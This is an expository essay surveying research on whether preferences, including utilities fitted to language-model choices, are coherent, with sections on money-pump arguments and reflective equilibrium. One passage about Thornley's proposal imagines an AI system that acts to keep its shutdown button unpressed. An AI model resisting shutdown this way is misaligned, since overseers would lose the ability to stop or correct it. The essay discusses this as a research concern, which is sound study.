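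Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values either. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its dominant one. These are a few stable errors about Denver's population rather than a conflict of values. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, people's dominant ordering protects children and pregnant women while the next largest protects doctors and executives, and both are recognisable moral views. The statistical method treats the two cases identically, so we have to examine the content of the orderings to tell whether they reflect values or errors.

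### Putting prices on preferences

Rankings also leave out how much better one option is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined systems that use a language model to put dollar values on a person's preferences, based on a description of that person. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. If the listed prices are $350 and $280, the morning flight is worth $50 more than its price and the evening flight $20 more, so the evening flight would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model gives $80 when asked for that figure directly, no single set of dollar values reproduces all its answers.

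Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They also checked whether comparing two offers directly gave the same result as adding up a chain of comparisons through other offers. They assigned each item the dollar value that best fit all the answers, assuming only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Large inconsistencies remained, particularly between the two kinds of question. The researchers had averaged repeated answers to each question, so repeating the questions more times would not have removed the inconsistencies.

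These are a model's judgments about someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict findings about what the model itself chooses. But they show that a model can rank options consistently without being consistent about how much more one is worth than another. A model that always ranks the morning flight higher passes every test of transitivity, whether it estimates the difference at $30 or $80.

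*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) attributes a similar pattern to the way these models produce answers. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. If the model has to answer with a single letter, its chance of writing "A" rather than "B" follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the two token scores in place of θ (divided by a constant called the temperature, which sets how random the output is). Every language model therefore fits a random utility model perfectly within a single question. But the scores belong to letters in a particular prompt, and the model's design doesn't ensure that an investment will get the same score when it is listed second or paired with a different alternative.

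Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, and the models rejected investments that were worse in every respect. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, and the changes in strength affected the models' choices only when two investments were almost equally attractive. An exchange rate, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life, by definition describes two equally attractive options. Averaging over both orders of presentation, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes much of the effect of position but not the effect of which other options are present.

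A model's apparent risk attitude can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, to different degrees, when they had to answer with a single token. But when Tak and colleagues let a small Qwen model reason before choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, its choices closely followed the expected amount of money and showed almost no aversion to risk. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running both formats on one model would be worthwhile, since a risk attitude that disappears when the model thinks first is a poor guide to what the model will do as an agent.

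### Whether preferred outcomes motivate

Even a stable ranking might affect only a model's answers to questions about it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes that they rank highly. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to seven models' choices in four domains: the lives of people of various religions, the lives of people of various nationalities, the lives of animals of various species, and policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

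The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each piece as a competition entry and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the entry won. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which did not see the outcomes, compared the two versions, shown in both orders.

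The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman ran comparisons that rule out the most likely objection, that the models always do their best or that the judges can't tell better work from worse. When they added an exhortation to perform well, that version won 76.8% of the time, reliably so in 25 of the 28 combinations. Describing the model as "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

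The outcome at stake did matter when the competition funded something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome attached. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so the drop may reflect trained reluctance to assist with harm rather than a general link between utility and effort. The main result also doesn't rule out an effect of two or three percentage points. But an effect that small would be hard to reconcile with the fitted utilities being goals in any strong sense, given how much effect a sentence of encouragement has.

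### How the results fit together

Mazeika and colleagues find increasingly coherent utilities, while Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering almost everywhere, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model follows the ranking levee, evacuation, supplies 80% of the time, and evacuation, supplies, levee the rest of the time. It picks the levee over each of the other options 80% of the time, and always picks evacuation over supplies. The first ranking predicts the more frequent choice in every pair, so it would score 100% on Mazeika and colleagues' measure of accuracy, which is calculated from those choices. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick the levee over supplies every time, 20 percentage points more often than it does. A single ordering can therefore predict what a model usually chooses without correctly describing how the choices come about.

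The groups also tested different models on different questions. The largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study include Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, while Chawla and colleagues' models have between 7 and 35 billion. Coherence may well continue to improve with capability, although Gemma 4, the second largest model in the later study, needs about three orderings for jokes. Many of the 500 outcomes are far apart in value (an asteroid impact and a free kayak, for instance), and almost any ranking gets those pairs right. Choosing between two strangers in front of a runaway car is harder. Buchanan and Foster's investments are easy to compare because they differ in only two numbers, which helps explain why the choices between them are almost perfectly transitive.

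The results of Ford and colleagues and of Zhou and Ackerman show that a model can rank outcomes consistently while giving incompatible amounts for the differences between them, and without putting more effort into the outcomes it ranks highest. The open-ended questions about burning museums don't test effort, because naming a painting is still an answer about which outcome is better. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. For now, the fitted utilities are good predictors of what a model will say when asked to compare outcomes, but whether they predict anything else has to be tested separately for each behaviour.

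### What choices cannot settle

All of these fits assume that an agent tends to choose what it values more. If we assume instead that the colleague tends to choose what she values less, scores of -3 for the levee, -2 for evacuation and 0 for supplies give every choice between the plans exactly the same probability as 3, 2 and 0 did before. The two versions therefore have the same held-out accuracy, and asking her to choose between the plans more times won't show which is right.

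Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is very general. They consider an observer who wants to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. The observer must also infer what they call the planner, which is whatever turns the person's rewards into actions, including her skill, biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that knowledge, because for each one there is a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same behaviour.

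Take a crew that closes a floodgate whenever the river is high and opens it whenever the river is low. Here are three explanations:

| Crew | Reward for its usual action | Reward for the opposite action | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | -1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine whatever the rewards |

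The anti-rational crew wants the district to flood but always chooses the action least likely to flood it. Every year, all three crews close the gate at the same moments as each other.

Now suppose a machine takes over the gate, with instructions to give the crew what it wants. If the machine accepts the rational explanation, it will run the gate as the crew did. If it accepts the anti-rational one, it will open the gate when the river is high. If it accepts the indifferent one, it has no reason to do anything in particular. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with scientific theories, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they make all the same predictions. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make all the same predictions about her, but an assistant acting on her behalf will behave differently depending on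 which one it adopts.

Some ambiguities about rewards are less serious. As with utilities, the scale and zero point of the rewards make no difference to what is best. If we know that an agent acts optimally, we can settle many other doubts by watching it in enough different environments, but this doesn't work if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, there is some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss any behaviour could incur.

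Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, doesn't rule out an anti-rational crew, absurd as that seems. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the crew's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of that description and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the crew does", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

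The same goes for more realistic explanations. If a rich account of a person's values and biases fits her behaviour, we can negate both her rewards and her planner. The negations cancel, so the new account fits the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept as reasonable is more complex than those in the table, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. An explanation that separates a person's values from her biases has to give the size of every bias. In one experiment, people had just been thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and those digits influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also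 have to settle what counts as a mistake. In 1974, people whom Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's gambles disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. They reply that in any reasonable language it is easy to add a minus sign or to define a reward for whatever the agent does. The reply seems right, because someone who designed a language to make the true explanation short would already have to know which explanation was true. Even if the conjecture is false, the argument from the two minus signs is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true explanation.

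The result also affects how to interpret language models' fitted utilities. Buchanan and Foster come close to the rational explanation when they read token scores as utilities, because they count any tendency to write "A" as valuing option A. The indifferent explanation fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding at least as well, since a model may only have a routine for answering questions about which outcome is better. Or it may value the outcomes but fail to connect them with the quality of its essay. We can't tell which from the choices and the essays, and a better fit to the choices wouldn't help.

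### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Inferring an evaluation function from an agent's choices requires assumptions beyond the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include views about which rewards are plausible and what counts as acting sensibly. People must already rely on shared assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge what other people want and where those people go wrong, and their judgments often agree.

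The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that an agent is more likely to take actions it values more. For two options, the usual formula is Bradley–Terry. This assumption rules out the anti-rational crew, but it also treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose an official wants the levee inspected but each week finds it slightly more convenient to wait, and so postpones the inspection nine weeks out of ten. The formula then wrongly scores postponing 2.2 higher than inspecting, and watching her do the same for another year would make us more confident in that score.

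Another approach is to describe the bias and estimate it together with the preferences. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for agents that plan only a few steps ahead and for agents that give too much weight to the immediate future. With such a model, we could conclude that the official does value the inspection but overrates this week's convenience. This approach works only if the model includes the bias she actually has. We would also need evidence that distinguishes procrastination from indifference, such as her paying in advance for an inspector she can't cancel. Even then, we would have to assume that the payment shows her real preference better than the weekly delays do.

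A less direct method uses tasks where we know what the person is trying to achieve. We can watch someone play chess when she is trying to win, learn what kinds of mistake she makes, and allow for those mistakes when we interpret behaviour whose goal we don't know. This also assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings. In a related method, a flexible model of the planner starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it as a promising first attempt.

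If we assume the wrong model of behaviour, we can mistake a consistent view for noise. Fitting a single ordering to people's Moral Machine choices treats the 26% that follow the status-protecting ordering as noise around the majority's view. Chawla and colleagues recover this minority view by fitting a mixture of orderings, which usually predicts unseen choices better. But the mixture assumes that noise in one comparison is independent of noise in another. They note that correlated noise could look the same as several orderings, and that their method can't separate the two. The mixture also predicts the same choices if we reverse every ordering along with the rule for choosing. Better prediction is therefore a reason to prefer one description of the choices to another, but it can't confirm that the agent chooses what it values.

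The cleanest way to test an inference method is to give an agent known preferences and see whether the method recovers them. Buchanan and Foster did something like this by training an open-weight model to choose investments according to a utility function with a preset level of risk aversion. The model's choices closely matched the targets. The researchers could safely assume noisy rationality because they knew what the model was meant to favour and that its training had rewarded acting accordingly. Researchers have no known preferences to check against when they study people, or models whose preferences emerged without anyone specifying them.

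## Whether inconsistency gives an agent a reason to change

The flood planner prefers the levee to evacuation, evacuation to supplies, and supplies to the levee. Suppose she has the levee plan, and a contractor offers to replace it with supplies for a fee of 1 unit. She prefers supplies, so she pays. She then pays him a second unit to replace supplies with evacuation, and a third to replace evacuation with the levee. She has the levee plan again but is 3 units poorer, and the contractor can repeat the same offers. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces this argument to the philosopher Donald Davidson and his co-authors.

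A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Many philosophers conclude from this that circular preferences are irrational. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Gustafsson sets out in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). One is that anyone who prefers X to Y would pay at least a tiny amount to trade Y for X. Without this assumption, the planner could keep her circular preferences and never pay to trade.

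### An agent that sees the offers coming

The contractor's scheme fails if the planner knows all three offers in advance, because she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the third offer if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her with the levee and 3 units poorer. Refusing the second would leave her with supplies and only 1 unit poorer, which she prefers. She therefore pays only for the first swap, which she wanted.

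Gustafsson changes the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The contractor first offers to go away if she pays him 1 unit, which would leave her with the levee. If she refuses, he will offer to swap the levee for evacuation, and if she refuses again, for supplies. Both swaps are free. She would accept supplies at the last step, so refusing evacuation would leave her with supplies, which she likes less. She would therefore accept evacuation if she refused to pay, but she prefers the levee to evacuation, even after paying 1 unit. So she pays, though she could have kept the levee for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the payment exceeds $1 million.

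This version assumes that she knows every offer, her preferences stay the same, and she expects to choose rationally later. The offers have to be possible but needn't be likely, because Gustafsson thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet.

He also assumes that only the options she can still reach should affect her choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this kind of restriction, since an agent can consider the whole sequence of offers before the first one. The planner could resolve to refuse every offer and remember that resolution. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer she would have to turn down supplies, which she prefers to the levee, even though no further offers would follow. If she changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers supplies, she has given up her cyclic preferences, as the argument said she should.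 And if she refuses only because accepting would complete a money pump, he thinks she is letting a sunk cost affect her choice.

The reply is fairly convincing about the planner's rationality, since she can keep her resolution only by refusing something she wants more. It is less convincing as a prediction, because some agents do stick to resolutions. A planner who did would end up 1 unit better off than one who didn't.

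### Violations other than cycles

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Her preferences aren't transitive, but they don't form a cycle of strict preference. Gustafsson creates one by adding small charges. If two lumps cost a cent and three cost two cents, the coffee drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

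People who make Allais's choices can also lose money. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the 66 tickets pay nothing, they prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. Suppose such a person learns that her ticket is not one of the 66, and must choose between $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. If she would take the $2,400, then when the 66 tickets pay nothing, she would pay before the draw to commit herself to the gamble, even though she could choose it later for free. If she would gamble, then when the 66 tickets pay $2,400, she would pay before the draw to commit herself to the sure money. This again assumes that what the 66 tickets would have paid doesn't affect her choice once she knows hers isn't one of them.

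Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses only what he calls almost a money pump. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for a small gain will pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, however small. The contractor can make his own cost as small as he likes, but not zero.

### When an agent can't rank its options

Gustafsson's full arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so it matters whether incomplete preferences also leave an agent worse off. The planner's colleague prefers the slightly improved levee plan (A+) to the original (A), but can't rank evacuation (B) against either. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains that no utility function fits such preferences, because B would need the same number as both A+ and A, which have different numbers.

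If she holds A+, her preferences allow her to swap it for B, and then B for A. She would end up with A when she could have kept A+.

Unlike the planner, the colleague can stop at either step. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The colleague has already given up A+, so under this policy she refuses A and keeps B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so refusing A goes against none of her preferences, and she still doesn't rank B against A or A+.

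Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards. Suppose an agent turns down X and then faces a choice between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Obeying would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

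Gustafsson has a pump that would force the colleague to pay if she ignored what she had turned down. She starts with the levee and faces up to four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the levee, pays 1 |
| 2 | Keeps the levee, pays 2 |
| 3 | Gets evacuation free |
| 4 | Gets evacuation, pays 1 |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the levee at no cost. But at the fourth offer she might pay 1 for evacuation, since she can't rank it against the levee. Gustafsson argues that she must therefore accept free evacuation at the third offer, because refusing it risks paying 1 for evacuation with no chance of an outcome she likes better than getting it free. At the second offer, she might then choose either the levee at a cost of 2 or free evacuation. By the same reasoning, she must pay 1 at the first offer to avoid the risk of ending up with the levee at a cost of 2.

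Thornley's policy removes both risks, so she can safely refuse every offer. Once she has refused free evacuation, she won't pay for it, and once she has refused to pay 1 for the levee, she won't pay 2.

Gustafsson considers a policy of this kind and objects that it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational. At the fourth offer, free evacuation is no longer available, and she doesn't prefer the levee to evacuation at a cost of 1. He seems right that nothing compels her to keep the policy, but she is still free to keep it, and Thornley only needs agents with incomplete preferences to be able to avoid losses. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, whereas Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires them.

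Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems show any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available to it. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, and the "complete class theorem", which does, assumes completeness and transitivity. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem that if an agent puts a price on every switch and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, its preferences contain no cycle. Shah acknowledged that pricing every switch already assumes completeness. He and Thornley eventually agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

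### What the policy costs

An agent following Thornley's policy has to remember what it has refused. If two officials with identical preferences both hold B and are offered A, the one who gave up A+ to get B must refuse, while the other may accept. An observer therefore can't tell from a single choice what either would do next time.

The agent also needs some idea of what offers are coming. Suppose the colleague holds A and could swap it for B, and then B for A+. If she sees only the first swap, she may decline it and never get A+. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to certain trades, which in effect fills the gaps in their preferences. In the discussion of their essay, Thornley answers that an agent that foresees A+ can make both swaps. If it knows only that the second offer might come, it can treat B as a gamble that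 might lead to A+.

That leaves agents that can't look ahead but whose designers can. Suppose there is an even chance that choosing B would lead to A+, and otherwise choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5

so a fixed preference wouldn't help. If B leads to A+ 60% of the time, always choosing B cuts the chance of missing out to 40%. Filling the gap reduces missed improvements only when some opportunities are likelier than others. They usually will be, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument does have some force for designers of short-sighted agents.

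Critics also doubt that the preferences stay incomplete in any way that matters. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a more general version of the policy, in which the agent considers the plans its preferences now permit and rules out any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. One reader objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete.

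Petersen answers that choosing a plan doesn't create a preference for it. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. When unforeseen options turn up later, the policy can force some choices between options that the agent can't rank. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups, its choice among the best options of the different groups always remains open.

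Whether this answers the critic depends on what we want the gaps for. Thornley hopes to use them to design AI systems that let people shut them down. The critic worries that a system which has settled on a plan where nobody presses the shutdown button would act to keep the button unpressed, and the fact that it could have chosen another plan would be little reassurance. Thornley also concedes the "serious limitation" that agents may have no reason to keep their gaps. If the colleague came to prefer A to B, she would start choosing A, which she doesn't now regard as worse than B. Her present preferences therefore give her no reason to object to the change, though they don't require it.

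### Whether any behaviour counts as coherent

Shah argued that coherence arguments can't show that advanced AI will pursue goals in any recognisable sense, because some utility function over whole histories fits any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his argument with a creature that twitches on the ground and might want only those exact twitches. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily fallen for a money pump, since she may have wanted a visit. The flood planner, too, might have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps.

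Gustafsson blocks this move by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. He treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having passed up a better deal. The argument then rules out some behaviour again, but only because he has added a view about what an agent may reasonably want.

Grace gives Shah a different reply, accepting that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent but saying that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a better one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by accepting a deal limited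 to evenings. Some utility function ranks this sequence first. But if the program really wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money that it cares about. That gives it a reason to change, and the change will probably affect its behaviour.

This requires preferences to be something inside an agent, separate from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the distinction with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. The example makes the distinction plausible, though Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how hard it is to tell the two cases apart from behaviour alone.

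Grace describes the result as a pressure towards coherence. This pressure could come from agents correcting themselves, designers wanting less waste, or competition in which wasteful agents lose. She expects agents to end up close to where they began. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on 12 than acquire a desire to ride a dolphin. So an agent that starts with ordinary goals should come to pursue them more effectively, with fewer of its efforts cancelling out.

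She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold before possible losses change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to bother with, respond by wanting to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Language models may often fail the third condition. If they put no more effort into outcomes they rank highly, as Zhou and Ackerman found, a cycle in their answers needn't keep them from anything they are trying to get.

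### Why the loss may not count as a reason

Even an agent that cares about outcomes may not have a reason to become coherent. The planner paid 3 units to go round the cycle and ended with the plan she started with, but she thought each of the three swaps was worth more than its fee. AI Impacts allows that an agent might conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements.

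The conflict can spread to other comparisons. Suppose the planner values a sandbag at $1 in some comparisons and $2 in others, and a shovel at $2 in all of them. A shovel is then worth two sandbags and also one. If she chains these judgments together, one sandbag is worth as much as two, and by continuing the chain she can justify almost any exchange. With standards that flexible, she could justify making her values less coherent just as well as making them more coherent.

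She does have one piece of evidence against the trip as a whole, since in a direct comparison she prefers the levee to the levee and 3 units less. She can conclude that the trip was good only by adding up the three swaps, and someone with circular preferences has little reason to trust that sum. But she also compared the plans directly at each swap, and nothing in her preferences makes the comparison of start and finish more important than the others. She has a reason to change if she also has a higher-order preference (a preference about which preferences to act on) for judging whole sequences by their results, but the money pump doesn't supply that preference. Most people probably do have one, and Grace suspects that incoherent creatures often want to reform in practice.

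### Which preference to give up

Cycles therefore cause losses for agents that will pay for what they prefer, meet someone able to make the right offers, and ignore options they have already passed up. Gaps need not cause losses for an agent that remembers its refusals and can foresee later offers. But when the planner has reason to break her cycle, she can't tell from the size of her loss where to break it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that defends coherence arguments, makes the same point about pizza toppings. Three toppings have six possible consistent orders, and any of them would stop a person from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

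The planner doesn't even need a complete order. She could drop her preference for supplies over the levee without replacing it. Petersen shows that once no cycle is left, no series of known offers can force her into a sure loss. She would be just as safe from the contractor if she dropped her preference for the levee over evacuation, or for evacuation over supplies. To choose which preference to drop, she has to go back to what she thinks about homes, safety and thrift.

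## Revising judgments and principles until they agree

A person whose preferences conflict can look for a principle to decide which one to give up. The principle may have consequences that seem wrong to her, and she then has to either accept them or change the principle. This method of adjusting judgments and principles until they agree is called reflective equilibrium, as is the state it aims for.

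The philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain how we justify rules of reasoning (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). We trust a rule because it gives the inferences we are confident in, and we trust a particular inference because it follows the rules. If a rule allows an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we aren't willing to change, we reject the inference. Goodman granted that this justification is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

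John Rawls coined the term "reflective equilibrium" and brought the method into ethics to defend his theory of justice. He started from considered judgments, which people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these judgments can be as general as "slavery is wrong" or as specific as a verdict on one town's flood defences. A judgment is a view the person holds, while a principle is a proposed description of her outlook and has to cover more than one case.

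The flood planner's colleague still has to reconcile her principle of saving the most lives per dollar with her judgment that the nursing home comes before the street. Under this method, she revises whichever she is less sure of. If she is less sure of the principle, she might change it to give priority to people who can't leave without help. But the new principle would also put a prison ahead of a school, so she may have to revise it again.

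This is the narrow version of the method, which uses only her judgments and principles. The wide version adds background theories. For example, an account of what a government owes to people in its care could give her a reason to treat the nursing home as an exception, and an explanation of how people come to make such judgments could make her trust her verdict less.

### A formal model

Critics object that the instruction to adjust judgments and principles to each other is too vague to follow. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond with a model that a computer can run.

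In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A position is any set of these sentences. The agent's commitments are the position she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but she can contradict herself indirectly, for instance by accepting the premises of an argument and denying its conclusion. She can also have no view on some sentences. A theory is a position with no contradictions, direct or indirect. Its sentences are its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

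Three measures each score a combination of theory and commitments as 1 - x², where x is a penalty. N is the number of sentences in the list, not counting negations.

| Measure | What it rewards | Penalty x |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A theory whose content matches the commitments | 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, plus 0.3 for each sentence in its content that the agent has no view on, all divided by N |
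| Systematicity | Few principles with many consequences | The number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences in the content |
| Faithfulness | Staying close to the initial commitments | 1 for each initial commitment the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by N |

Because the model squares the penalties, small mismatches cost little and further ones cost more. With five sentences, the first full mismatch lowers the score by 0.04 and the second by another 0.12. The total is a weighted sum:

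Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 in their main examples.

The procedure starts with the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. It holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest total, then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest total. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several new options tie for best, it picks one at random. The procedure always stops because the total never falls and there are finitely many combinations.

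Beisbart and colleagues count the result as a reflective equilibrium only if the theory is consistent with the commitments and no other combination of the two has a higher total. In a full equilibrium, the theory also implies every commitment and nothing else.

### The nursing home and the street

We can represent the colleague's problem in the model as five sentences. One is her principle that each dollar should go where it saves the most lives. The other four are verdicts that the hospital should come before the warehouse, the school before the golf club, the housing estate before the holiday homes, and the nursing home before Mill Street. The principle implies the first three verdicts and the opposite of the last. Suppose she starts by accepting all four verdicts, with no view yet on the principle.

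The first step is to choose a theory. The principle alone contradicts one commitment and contains one sentence she has no view on, so x = 1.3/5 = 0.26 and account is 1 - 0.26² = 0.932. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, and the total is 0.976. A theory that lists her four verdicts would fit them almost perfectly, but its systematicity would be only 0.64 and its total 0.801. No other theory scores higher than the principle.

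The second step is to revise her commitments. She adds the principle to them and has three options for the nursing home:

| Nursing-home verdict | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.960 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Drop it and take no view | 0.996 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.995 |
| Reverse it | 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.996 |

She reverses the verdict, and the procedure stops in a full equilibrium. But this result depends on the weights. Keeping the verdict lowers the account score by 0.04 and reversing it lowers the faithfulness score by 0.04, so she reverses it only because account has the larger weight. If we swap those two weights, she keeps both the verdict and the principle that contradicts it. No other combination has a higher total, but this isn't a reflective equilibrium by Beisbart and colleagues' definition.

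The model also leaves out how sure she is of each judgment, which was supposed to determine what she revises. It counts her verdict on the nursing home as one of four, so a conviction she would never abandon has the same weight as a passing opinion about a golf club. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would be easy to give commitments different weights, but they left weights out to keep the number of adjustable quantities low.

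### Whether the procedure finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments on a list of seven sentences, and 95% ended in a state with the highest possible total score. In another 500, they used four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, and 88% ended in such a state. Of these best states, 75% in the first group and 65% in the second were full equilibria, so about 71% and 57% of all runs reached one. A run can miss the best state because each step changes either the agent's theory or her commitments, and sometimes she can only do better by changing both at once.

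One of their examples shows how an agent can alternate between adjusting her commitments and adjusting her principles. She starts with five commitments that no single principle covers. She first adopts two principles and adjusts her commitments to match them exactly. Now that the fit is perfect, losing a little of it matters almost not at all, so she drops one of the principles to gain systematicity. She then drops the commitment that only this principle had supported.

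These are very small problems. An agent can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so seven sentences allow 3^7 = 2,187 sets of commitments, while 30 sentences allow more than 200 trillion. Nobody could compare that many sets. Beisbart and colleagues concede that their steps are far more demanding than the piecemeal adjustments Goodman described. They suggest letting the agent change at most one commitment at a time, which would be more realistic.

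### People who face their own inconsistencies

Economists have tested how people revise their choices or principles when the two conflict, using the axioms of decision theory as the principles. In 1952, Allais showed the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of choices, and Savage's answers violated an axiom of his own theory that is closely related to the independence axiom. Savage changed his answers and wrote that he had corrected an error.

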